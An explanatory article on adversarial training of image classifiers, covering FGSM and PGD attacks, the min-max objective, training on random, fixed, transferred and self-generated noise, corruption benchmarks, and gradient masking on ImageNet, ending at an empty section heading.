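# Adversarial training on a network's own perturbations and on perturbations transferred from other networks

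## How does adversarial training work, and where can its noise come from?

Adversarial training teaches a neural network to classify inputs correctly even after someone has altered them with small, deliberately chosen noise. Researchers use it mostly on image classifiers, where a change too faint for a person to notice can turn a correct label into a wrong one. During training, they add such noise to the images and adjust the network until it still gives the correct labels. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) calls it the most widely used strategy for making networks robust, and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) calls it the dominant defence.

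The noise in adversarial training can come from the network being trained, from other networks, from a set prepared in advance, or from a random number generator. A network that withstands noise from one source may still fail on noise from another, so much of what the training achieves depends on the source.

### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel (three per pixel if the image is in colour). We call this list *x* and scale it so that every number lies between 0 and 1. The classifier is a function f_θ that turns *x* into one score for each possible label and outputs the label with the highest score. The symbol θ stands for the network's weights, which are the adjustable numbers (often many millions) that determine how pixels become scores.

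The loss L(f_θ(*x*), *y*) measures the network's error, where *y* is the correct label. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which converts the scores to probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, 0.5 gives about 0.7, and 0.01 gives about 4.6. For each small batch of images, the backpropagation algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. The gradient has one entry per weight, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. The training program then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and goes on to the next batch.

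Backpropagation can also compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL. The weights stay fixed, and the gradient has one entry per pixel, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became brighter. Ordinary training doesn't use this gradient, but someone who wants the network to fail can use it to decide whether to brighten or darken each pixel.

### Adversarial examples and the budget

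*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines adversarial examples as inputs that an adversary has designed to make a machine learning system produce erroneous outputs. The term goes back to Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who described the phenomenon in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make the network output a different label they had chosen. They pictured the resulting examples as lying in small "pockets" around ordinary images, which random sampling near an image would rarely hit. They also observed that an example made for one network often fools another, so other networks are a possible source of training noise.

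The perturbation δ is the change added to an input *x*, so the altered input is *x* + δ. A budget, ε, limits the size of δ. Without a limit the problem would be trivial, because an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. For images, the budget usually caps the change to each pixel separately, so every entry of δ lies between −ε and ε. The allowed inputs then fill a box around *x*, and S denotes the set of perturbations that keep the input inside this box. Other budgets cap the overall length of the perturbation or the number of pixels it changes.

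The size of ε depends on the data. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) let each pixel change by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and by up to 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that are nearly pure black and white. ε has to be small enough that the correct label stays the same. They point out that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniform grey, and then no classifier could be right.

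A per-pixel cap is a crude model of a real attacker, who need not stay within it. Carlini and colleagues grant this but defend the cap because it gives an exact quantity to work on, and because a network that fails within it will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. A network that withstands changes within the cap may still fail against changes that exceed it.

### Two ways to compute the noise

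The cheapest attack is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. It computes the input gradient once and moves every pixel by the full budget:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x), y)\big)$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient for each pixel, +1 or −1, and discards its size. Suppose the loss changes linearly with the pixels. Then changing pixel *i* by δᵢ adds gᵢδᵢ to the loss, where gᵢ is that pixel's entry in the gradient. Each pixel has its own limit, so changing one doesn't reduce how far the others can change. The loss therefore rises most when every pixel changes by its full limit in the direction given by the sign of gᵢ, however small gᵢ is.

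The weak point is the straight line. FGSM measures the slope at *x* and then jumps to a corner of the box, where the slope may be quite different. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes smaller steps and measures the slope again after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^t), y)\big)\Big)$$

Here *xᵗ* is the input after *t* steps, α is the step size, and Π stands for projection. For a per-pixel budget, projection means clipping any pixel that is more than ε from its original value to the nearest value within that limit. Implementations usually also keep each pixel within the valid brightness range. The method is called descent, which is slightly confusing because the attack increases the loss by descending on its negative.

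Step size and step count have to fit the budget. *SORA* (2026), a work on faster adversarial training, uses a step size of 2/255 for ten steps and 4/255 for two. With a budget of 8/255, ten steps of 2/255 could move a pixel 20/255 in one direction, but clipping stops it at 8/255. The extra steps let the pixel reverse direction if the gradient changes sign. If the steps are too small, the search can't reach the edge of the budget. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, trained with ten steps of 0.01 under a nominal budget of 0.3. They note that this search, which began at the unaltered input, could move a coordinate by at most 0.10.

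PGD normally starts at a random point in the box instead of at *x*. The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* explains that without random starts, training can produce a loss that is shallow at *x* but steep right beside it, so an attack that always starts at *x* takes its first step in a useless direction.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small on unaltered images. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average *worst* loss small:

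$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximum in the formula is the highest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause for one image and the current weights. 𝔼 averages this loss over images and their labels, and the outer minimum finds the weights that make the average lowest. Mądry and colleagues centred their work on this objective and traced its form back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who published papers on decision theory in 1939 and 1945. They interpret the inner problem as the attack and the outer problem as the training.

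Because the maximum is inside the minimum, the attacker moves second and tailors the noise to the network's current weights. Fixing the noise first and then training the network reverses this order and makes the problem easier.

A low value of this objective would be a strong guarantee, because if even the worst perturbation in the box causes little loss, none of them fools the network. But nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network in reasonable time. FGSM and PGD instead find some perturbation with a high loss, and its loss is a lower bound on the maximum. A low loss during adversarial training can therefore mean either that the box contains no harmful perturbation or that the search missed one.

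### One training step, in order

With PGD as the inner search, a single step of adversarial training runs like this:

1. Draw a batch of images with their correct labels, say 100 of them.
2. Hold the weights fixed. For each image pick a random starting point in the box and run PGD for K steps, which gives one perturbation per image.
3. Feed the perturbed images to the network and compute the loss against the original labels. A perturbed cat still counts as a cat.
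4. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights, treating the perturbations as constants.
5. Move the weights a small way in the direction that lowers the loss, and discard the perturbations.

The weights change slightly after each batch, so PGD has to search again on the next batch. When an image appears again in a later pass through the data, PGD computes a new perturbation against a network that has since been trained to resist the old one.

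The fourth step treats the perturbations as constants, even though they depend on the weights. The usual justification is Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation theory, which says that the gradient of a maximum can be found by locating the maximising point and taking the ordinary gradient there. The theorem assumes a smooth function and an exact maximum, but common network components make the loss non-smooth, and PGD only approximates the maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge both gaps and use the gradient anyway. The tutorial's rule of thumb is that a better inner search brings practice closer to the theorem, which is a reason to train with a strong attack.

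Strong attacks take a lot of computation because each PGD step needs its own input gradient. Ten steps plus the weight update take roughly eleven times as much computation as an ordinary training step. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) attributes all the extra computation in adversarial training to the search for perturbations. Much of the interest in noise from a single step or from other networks comes from wanting to reduce this computation.

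Researchers also differ on how many clean images to keep in training. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted the losses on clean and perturbed images equally, while Mądry and colleagues replaced every training image with its perturbed version. Keeping some clean images tends to improve accuracy on clean inputs.

### A linear example

A classifier simple enough to work out by hand shows how much the source of the noise matters. It has 1,000 inputs, close to the number of pixels in an MNIST digit (784). It multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to get a score. A positive score means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". Every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and the noise budget is ε = 0.05. Suppose a picture of a cat has a score of +3.

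The classifier's own worst perturbation lowers each input that has a positive weight by 0.05 and raises each input that has a negative weight by 0.05. Each change lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, so the 1,000 changes together lower it by 5, from +3 to −2, and the classifier's label switches from cat to dog. FGSM finds exactly this perturbation because it assumes the score is linear, which is true here. PGD reaches the same perturbation if it takes enough steps.

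Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down by 0.05, each toss still moves the score by 0.005, but about half the moves cancel the other half. The average shift is zero, and the standard deviation is √1,000 × 0.005, or about 0.16. The coin tosses could produce the adversarial perturbation, but pushing the cat's score below zero would take a shift 19 standard deviations from the average, which will never happen in practice.

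Noise from another network falls in between. Suppose a second classifier, with weights of the same size, agrees with the first on the sign of 700 weights and disagrees on 300. The perturbation that most harms the second classifier moves the first classifier's score the harmful way on 700 inputs and the helpful way on 300, for a net shift of 3.5 − 1.5 = 2. The cat's score drops from +3 to +1, so it keeps its label, but a cat with a score of +1.5 would lose it. In general, if the signs agree on a share *p* of the inputs, the shift is 5 × (2*p* − 1). This is zero at 50% agreement and 5 when all the signs match.

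Goodfellow and colleagues used this kind of arithmetic to argue that adversarial examples need no exotic explanation. The worst shift equals ε times the average size of a weight times the number of inputs, so it grows in proportion to the number of inputs while the change to each input stays the same size. The shift from random noise grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. At 100,000 inputs, fewer than in a typical colour photograph, the worst shift would be 500 and the shift from random noise would be 1.6.

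The same example shows what training against the worst perturbation demands. In a linear classifier the inner maximum has an exact solution: the worst perturbation always takes ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values off the score for the correct class. Label cats *y* = +1 and dogs *y* = −1, and write *s* for the score. The worst-case loss is then

$$\log\Big(1 + \exp\big(-(y s - \varepsilon \textstyle\sum_i |w_i|)\big)\Big)$$

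Changing the signs of the weights does not shrink the sum of their sizes. To lower this loss, training must increase the correct score relative to that sum, for instance by reducing the weights on inputs that do little to distinguish cats from dogs.

A perturbation computed once and then frozen is much easier to resist, because it matches the signs of the old weights. If training flipped the signs of half the weights, the frozen pattern would shift the score by 0, while a freshly computed one would still shift it by 5. The classifier would look immune to the noise in its training data but be exactly as vulnerable as before. So drastic a change would normally ruin the classification of clean images as well, but flipping fewer signs would still cancel part of the frozen pattern's effect.

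### Where training noise can come from

Noise *reacts* to training if changing the network's weights changes the noise the network receives next. The five main sources differ in whether their noise reacts and in how strong it is. The last column gives the shift in the linear example.

| Source of noise | What determines it | Reacts to what the network learns? | Shift in the linear example |
|---|---|---|---|
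| Random noise | Chance, with a new draw each time | No | About 0.16 |
| Fixed set | One computation before training | No | Depends on the patterns, at most 5 |
| Other networks | The gradients of one or more source networks | No, if the sources stay frozen | 2, at 70% agreement |
| Own one-step attack (FGSM) | One gradient on the current weights | Yes | 5 |
| Own multi-step attack (PGD) | Many gradients on the current weights | Yes | 5 |

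Random noise takes almost no computation to generate, and its patterns never repeat, so the network cannot memorise it. But it almost never points in a harmful direction, for the reason given in the arithmetic above. Goodfellow and colleagues describe adversarial training as searching the same set of noisy inputs and keeping only those that are very hard to classify correctly.

A fixed set contains perturbations that are never recomputed. They can have any origin, including the network itself at an earlier stage. Rivas and Frank used both fixed and regenerated noise to train classifiers that predict from census records whether a person earns above a threshold. One training set contained ten PGD copies made on a frozen model, while the main method regenerated the noise on the current model for every batch. Szegedy and colleagues took an intermediate approach. They kept a pool of adversarial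 examples and continually replaced a random part of it, so the noise lagged behind changes in the network.

Noise from other networks is also adversarial, but it targets different weights. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) mixes noise from fixed, pretrained networks with noise from the network being trained. It uses the other networks because the network in training cannot weaken noise that does not depend on its own weights. This noise can also be a fixed set, computed once and reused throughout training, because the source networks' gradients on the training images never change. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026), a benchmark for systems that spot faked media, separates the two sources for comparison, with one group of training strategies that uses examples built on the detector's own architecture and a "surrogate" group that uses examples built on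 other architectures.

The network's own perturbations change whenever its weights change. In the linear example, one step and many steps give the same noise, but in a real network the loss is curved, so they give different noise. A network trained against FGSM can reduce its loss by becoming more robust, or by changing the shape of the loss near each image so that a single gradient no longer points towards the harmful perturbations, which is a form of gradient masking. PGD is less prone to this problem because it recomputes the gradient at every step, but it needs correspondingly more computation.

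### Testing with the network's weights and without them

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a trained classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under attack. Robust accuracy means little unless the attack and its budget are stated, because a network might keep most of its accuracy against FGSM and almost none against PGD at the same budget.

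In a white-box test, the attacker has the network's weights and runs FGSM, PGD or a stronger attack directly on it. Tramèr and colleagues also give this attacker access to the architecture, the training data and even the random numbers used in training. In a transfer test, the attacker knows how the developers trained the target but lacks its weights. The attacker trains a separate source network, computes perturbations on it, and applies them to the target. This is one kind of black-box attack; in another, the attacker queries the target and learns from its outputs.

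In theory, the white-box test makes the transfer test redundant. An attacker with the weights can do everything that an attacker without them can do, so true white-box robustness implies robustness to transferred noise, but robustness to transferred noise doesn't imply white-box robustness. For example, the classifier still labels the cat with a score of +3 correctly under the other network's perturbation, but not under its own. A developer who ran only the transfer test would badly overestimate that classifier's robustness.

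In practice, white-box attacks search for harmful perturbations by following the target's gradients. If those gradients are misleading, the search fails and the network looks robust, even though harmful perturbations exist within the allowed size limit. Transferred perturbations do not depend on the target's gradients, so they can include harmful ones that the search missed. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend testing transfer from a source network as similar to the target as possible. They also recommend checking that transferred noise succeeds less often than white-box noise. If it succeeds more often, the white-box attack was defective, because an attacker with the target's weights could have used the transferred noise too.

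A network trained on one attack may resist mainly that attack, so testing it with the same attack tends to overstate its robustness. Any attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, since a better search might have fooled the network on more images. The right way to combine several attacks is image by image. If one attack fools a network on 30 of 100 test images and a second fools it on 30 different ones, its robust accuracy appears to be 70% under either attack alone but is actually at most 40%.

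## Is it enough to train on random noise?

Random noise takes very little computation to produce, but training on it gave almost no protection against FGSM when Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on MNIST digits in 2014. They let each pixel change by up to 0.25 on a 0-to-1 brightness scale. With no defence, their maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. A second network, trained on digits in which every pixel moved up or down by 0.25 at random, misclassified 86.2%. A third, trained on digits with noise spread evenly between −0.25 and 0.25, misclassified 90.4%. A network trained on its own FGSM perturbations misclassified 17.9%.

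Training on random noise with the same per-pixel limit as the attack therefore made almost no difference. The networks' average confidence on misclassified examples was also just as high, at about 97%, compared with 81% for the network trained on FGSM perturbations.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tested the FGSM-trained network on adversarial examples computed on the undefended network. The FGSM-trained network misclassified 19.6% of them, slightly more than it did of examples computed on itself, which hints that FGSM missed some perturbations that could fool it. The undefended network misclassified 40.9% of the examples computed on the FGSM-trained network.

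### Why noise of the same size teaches so little

In the linear example, the worst perturbation lowers the cat's score of +3 by 5, while random noise of the same size typically moves it by about 0.16. The loss is 0.0486 for the clean picture, about 0.0492 on average under random noise, and 2.13 under the worst perturbation. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, so random noise leads to almost no change in them. About half of the random draws raise the cat's score and make the picture easier to classify, an effect that Goodfellow and colleagues also pointed out.

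Louder noise teaches more, and a formula shows how loud it has to be. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, considered Gaussian noise, which adds to each pixel an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If a linear classifier misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

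$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations, and for 1% it gives −2.33. A linear classifier that errs on 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1 therefore misclassifies some image only 0.23 away from the clean one. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a typical noisy copy is σ√3,072, or about 5.5, from the original, more than twenty times as far as the nearest error.

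The same formula applies to the cat picture, which lies 0.95 from the linear classifier's boundary. For 1% of noisy copies to cross that boundary, σ has to reach about 0.41, eight times the adversarial budget of 0.05. Goodfellow and colleagues kept their random noise within the same limit as the attack, so it had little chance of working.

Real networks are not linear, but Ford and colleagues found that many behave as if they were at this scale. For each test image, they measured the σ at which a network's error rate was 1%, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. Most images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, fell close to the linear prediction. Training on Gaussian noise and adversarial training both increased σ and the distance to the nearest error, though noise training increased σ more and adversarial training increased the distance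 more. The exception was an adversarially trained MNIST network, which resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary network but did no better in noise.

They also used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which doesn't require the classifier to be linear. If any classifier errs on a share μ of noisy copies of an image, with μ below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A classifier that still makes a fair number of errors in noise must therefore have adversarial examples near the noisy images, though the theorem doesn't cover clean images. Eliminating errors in noise is hard. One CIFAR-10 network trained with noise at σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on its noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images.

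Training on loud random noise helps against a real attack, but on photographs the protection is weak even when the attack's budget is very small. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, trained a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5. They attacked it with 200 steps of PGD and a budget of 0.001, which is about a quarter of one brightness level out of 255 and about thirty times smaller than the usual 8/255. Accuracy under attack was 18.1% for an ordinary network, 28.1% for the noise-trained one and 58.5% for an adversarially trained one. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, similar noise raised accuracy under PGD from 55.8% to 73.6%.

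Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, report a much stronger effect on a synthetic visual task for which they could approximate unlimited training data. Restricting the attacker to images that the task could produce cut adversarial errors by 90%, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect. The remaining errors were mostly near the true boundary between the classes, where people also find the images hard to classify. The supply of data may explain much of the contrast with photographs, since Ford and colleagues' network was much less accurate on noisy test images than on noisy training images.

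### Distortions that nobody chose

Most of the noise in a deployed classifier's inputs comes from weather, cheap cameras and file compression, and is not designed to fool the network. Training on random noise seems a more natural way to prepare for these corruptions than for attacks.

The best-known evidence that training on random noise is not enough comes from Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. They compared how well people and networks sorted images into 16 everyday categories such as dog, car and chair. People saw each image for a fifth of a second. Each network was a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on one type of distortion, at strengths from none to severe. Wherever human results were available, each network did much better than people on the distortion it was trained on.

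The advantage mostly disappeared on other distortions. Salt-and-pepper noise turns a random share of the pixels black or white, while uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel. The two look much alike to a person, but the network trained on salt-and-pepper noise stayed close to chance (6.25%) on uniform noise, and the network trained on uniform noise did just as badly on salt-and-pepper noise.

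Training on more types of distortion did not fix this. Geirhos and colleagues trained two further networks on eight types of image each, leaving out uniform noise for one and salt-and-pepper noise for the other. Both networks did well on all the types they were trained on. On the missing noise they scored between 11% and 14%, whereas a network trained specifically on that noise scored above 70%.

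People and distortion-trained networks also make different mistakes. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, reanalysed these data to see which categories get confused and in which direction, for example whether dogs are mistaken for bears more often than bears for dogs. People showed some imbalance in 71% of category pairs, but it was usually slight. Ordinary networks showed imbalances in about 45% of pairs, but these were much larger because the networks' errors were concentrated in a few answers. Training on a single distortion brought the share to 50%, and training on a mixture of noises brought it to 58%. It also made the imbalances smaller, but the errors were still less widely spread than people's.

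### Tuned noise and trained noise

Rusak and colleagues got a more encouraging result with a different method. They started with a network already trained on ImageNet, added Gaussian noise to only half of each batch, and tuned σ. They tested on ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies 15 corruptions, each at five strengths, to ImageNet photographs. At the best setting, σ = 0.5, average accuracy rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 76%. Part of that gain came from training on noise similar to some of the test corruptions, since three of the 15 are types of noise. On the other 12, accuracy still rose from 42.3% to 47.1%.

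This result conflicts less directly with that of Geirhos and colleagues than it seems to. Rusak and colleagues note that the earlier experiments used far stronger noise. Gaining five points on corruptions that an ordinary network already classifies correctly 40% of the time is also different from improving a network whose accuracy is close to chance.

They then replaced the Gaussian noise with noise from a second, very small network, which turns random numbers into noise for each pixel separately. This generator doesn't take the image as input, so it can't tailor the noise to it, and the noise has a fixed overall length, which limits its strength. Training alternates between the two networks: the generator changes its noise to raise the classifier's loss, and the classifier learns to withstand it. Half of each batch stays clean, 30% carries the generator's current noise, and 20% carries noise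 from earlier versions so that the classifier stays robust to them. At regular intervals, a new generator starts from scratch.

The noise the generator finds is far more harmful than Gaussian noise. An ordinary network failed on the median image when the generator's noise reached a length of 16, compared with 39 for Gaussian noise. After joint training, the classifier withstood the generator's noise up to a length of 95, while a network trained on Gaussian noise withstood it only up to 32. But on the 12 corruptions that are not noise, the jointly trained classifier's accuracy was 47.7%, less than a percentage point above that of a network trained on tuned Gaussian noise. The generator adapts as the classifier learns, but it can only choose a distribution from which the noise for each pixel is drawn independently, and most corruptions do not take that form.

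### Does adversarial training help against corruptions?

Adversarial training does not use any of these corruptions either, and researchers disagreed for some years about whether it helps against them. Ford and colleagues found that it improved average accuracy on a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, and that its largest advantage over training on Gaussian noise was on blurred images. Rusak and colleagues found the opposite on ImageNet-C. The table gives some of their results for three ResNet-50s, as percentages of images classified correctly.

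| Corruption | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29 | 58 | 21 |
| Defocus blur | 39 | 47 | 21 |
| Glass blur | 27 | 38 | 31 |
| Snow | 33 | 35 | 24 |
| Fog | 46 | 44 | 6 |
| Low contrast | 39 | 39 | 8 |
| Pixelation | 45 | 55 | 53 |
| JPEG compression | 53 | 62 | 56 |
| Average of all 15 | 39 | 49 | 29 |

The adversarially trained network had also lost about 15 points of clean accuracy, which explains part of its poor average but not the sharp drop in its accuracy on foggy images. AlexNet, an older network, gained about one point on the benchmark overall when trained against universal perturbations.

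Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, traced much of the disagreement to the perturbation budget. Earlier comparisons used published networks trained with budgets suited to adversarial attacks. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, accuracy was 74.6% with ordinary training, 73.8% with adversarial training at the usual budget of 8/255, and 82.7% with adversarial training at 1/255. A large budget reduces clean accuracy so much that it cancels the benefit. At the small budget, clean accuracy was 93.3%, compared with 95.1% for ordinary training.

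The gain was much smaller on larger photographs. With 100 ImageNet categories, adversarial training raised accuracy on corrupted images from 47.5% to only 47.7% when the budget limited the change to each pixel, and to 48.4% when it limited the overall length of the perturbation. Augmenting the training images with mixtures of ordinary transformations did better than adversarial training on both datasets, and combining it with a variant of adversarial training did better still.

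In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 with each of many forms of adversarial training and tested it on CIFAR-10 images with corruptions not used in training, at the strongest level. Plain adversarial training at 8/255 scored 75.2%, nine points below its clean accuracy of 84.3%. In Kireev and colleagues' tests, ordinary training lost about twenty points, even averaged over all corruption strengths. The set-ups differ, but adversarial training seems to lower a network's clean accuracy while reducing how much it loses under corruption. Wang and colleagues did not test an ordinarily trained network, so their results rank the adversarial methods but don't show whether any of them beats ordinary training.

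The paper's own method, which averages the weights of networks that specialise in clean images and in different kinds of attack, scored 77.8%. Three other methods that also train against several kinds of attack scored between 37% and 54%. The variety of attacks may not explain these low scores. A simpler method that averages the losses from two kinds of attack scored 74%, and one of the three weak methods rose from 48% to 86% on a related test when a larger network replaced the ResNet-18.

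There is also evidence from sound. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on recordings that focus on individual birds and tested them on recordings from microphones left running in the field. Adversarial training improved the average precision score on unattacked test recordings by up to 10.5% in relative terms. Because the two sets of recordings differ naturally, this result is more relevant to deployment than results on synthetic fog. But the method perturbs the network's weights during training as well as its inputs, so the perturbed inputs may not account for all of the improvement.

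### Which kinds of noise carry over

Some failures of training on random noise come from using a single noise strength. Kireev and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.05 added to every image, then measured its loss at other strengths. The loss was lowest just below 0.05 and rose in both directions, so the network did worse on *weaker* noise than on the noise used in training. In images with thousands of pixels, Gaussian noise with a given σ nearly always has about the same overall length, so the training images form a thin shell around each original. A low average loss on that shell doesn't guarantee a low loss inside it, whereas adversarial training searches the whole region up to the maximum perturbation size. Leaving half of each batch clean largely fixed the problem and raised accuracy on corrupted images from 80.5% to 85.0%.

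A network can also overfit to fine details of the noise. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier on Gaussian noise, and it scored 57% on the benchmark's strongest Gaussian noise when they added the noise directly. It scored only 10% on the benchmark's published files, where JPEG compression had slightly altered the same noise. This overfitting also depends on the training recipe. Rusak and colleagues trained the same architecture with noise of one fixed strength and left half the images in each batch clean. Their network averaged 61% on the compressed Gaussian noise, compared with 40% for Ford and colleagues' network.

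Geirhos and colleagues trained their networks on a wide range of noise strengths, so training at a single strength can't explain their results. More likely, networks trained on severe noise learn tricks that work for only one type of noise. Salt-and-pepper noise turns some pixels pure black or white and leaves the rest unchanged, so a network can do well by ignoring the black and white ones. Uniform noise disturbs every pixel a little, so that trick fails and a network has to average over neighbouring pixels instead. Mild noise leaves enough of the image intact that a network can manage by relying less on fine detail, which helps against many corruptions.

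That would also fit the pattern in the table. Gaussian noise helped most on blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, which all spoil fine detail. Fog and low contrast keep the detail but make it fainter across the whole image, so a network that has learned to discount faint variations may well discount what is left of the object. Kireev and colleagues found that accuracy on fog and low contrast fell under every method they compared, including adversarial training at a small budget. When Rusak and colleagues let their generator produce noise in which neighbouring pixels vary together, accuracy on snow rose from 36% to 39%, presumably because snowflakes cover several pixels at once.

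Resistance to small worst-case perturbations carries over to random noise much more readily than the reverse. Kireev and colleagues found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 worked best with perturbations of length up to 0.1. This training helped against corruptions about ten times as long, although resistance to adversarial perturbations barely extends beyond the length used in training. Similarly, by the formula for linear classifiers, an image 0.1 from the boundary in the worst direction keeps its label for 99% of Gaussian noise samples with a length of about 2.4.

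## Why does training on a network's own one-step attacks fail?

FGSM noise fools networks far more often than random noise of the same size, and training on it made Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST network much better at resisting FGSM. But FGSM computes the noise from the network being trained, so the loss can fall either because the network has become harder to fool or because FGSM has become worse at finding noise that fools it.

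### Two ways to reach a low loss

Tramèr and colleagues wrote these two outcomes as conditions on the trained network. In the first, no perturbation within the budget causes a high loss, and FGSM reports this correctly:

$$L\big(f_\theta(x_{\text{FGSM}}),\, y\big) \;\approx\; \max_{\delta \in S} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \;\approx\; 0$$

In the second, harmful perturbations still exist, but FGSM misses them:

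$$L\big(f_\theta(x_{\text{FGSM}}),\, y\big) \;\ll\; \max_{\delta \in S} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

Training computes only the left-hand side, which is low in both cases, so the objective gives the first solution no advantage over the second. Tramèr and colleagues call the second solution degenerate and compare it to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective without doing what its designer intended.

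A small change to the linear cat classifier shows how the second solution can arise. Each of its 1,000 inputs has a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, the budget is 0.05, and the picture's score is +3. Suppose that changing an input with a positive weight by δ no longer adds 0.1δ to the score but

$$c(\delta) = 0.1\,\delta - \frac{0.005}{\pi}\,\sin(40\pi\delta)$$

and that inputs with negative weights have the mirror image of this curve. The sine term is a ripple. It is zero at δ = 0 and at both ends of the budget, so it changes neither the clean score nor the effect of a full-budget change. But at δ = 0 it reverses the slope from +0.1 to −0.1. FGSM measures the slope there, moves every input the wrong way, and *raises* the cat's score from +3 to +8. The loss on this "adversarial" example is 0.0003. The perturbation that fooled the original classifier still lowers the score to −2, with a loss of 2.13.

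The ripple does not protect the classifier from an attack that measures the slope away from the original input. If the attacker first moves each input to a random point within the budget, the slope there has the correct sign for two-thirds of the inputs.

### The diagnosis on ImageNet

The network that Tramèr and colleagues examined came from *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), the first paper to apply adversarial training to ImageNet. Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception v3, a standard image classifier of the time, and perturbed half the images in each batch. Their one-step attack was a slight variant of FGSM that made the network's least likely label more probable instead of raising the loss for the correct label.

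The training made the network more accurate against one-step attacks. With pixels changing by up to 16 brightness levels, it classified 73.9% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 29.5% for an ordinary Inception v3. But when the attacker took many small steps towards the least likely label, accuracy was only 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for the ordinary network. Kurakin and colleagues found that multi-step perturbations transferred poorly between networks, and thought this would indirectly protect against attackers who lacked the weights.

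Tramèr and colleagues tested that protection. The table gives the share of ImageNet images whose top label was wrong, with a budget of 16/256.

| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One step on the network's own gradient | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step, transferred from Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Two steps on the network's own gradient | 86.3% | 58.3% |
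| A random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

The transferred attack did less damage to the ordinary network than an attack using that network's own gradient, as expected, but it did more damage to the adversarially trained network than the equivalent attack did. The one-step attack on the adversarially trained network's own gradient must therefore have missed perturbations that work.

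The last row is an attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed to escape the ripples near the image. It uses half the budget to move every pixel up or down at random, computes the gradient at the new point, and uses the other half to step in that direction. With only one gradient computation, it raised the adversarially trained network's error from 26.6% to 64.8%. It also beat the attack that took two gradient steps, so the first of those steps was less useful than a random one.

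They also measured the distortion directly on 1,000 images, using the loss that a multi-step attack reached as a stand-in for the true maximum. The one-step attack achieved 19% of this loss on the ordinary network and 7% on the adversarially trained one. The cosine similarity between the one-step and multi-step perturbations (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) fell from 0.13 to 0.02 after adversarial training. The average length of the gradient rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so the loss had not become flat around the images, but the gradient pointed in less useful directions.

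### Weaker noise, not just familiar noise

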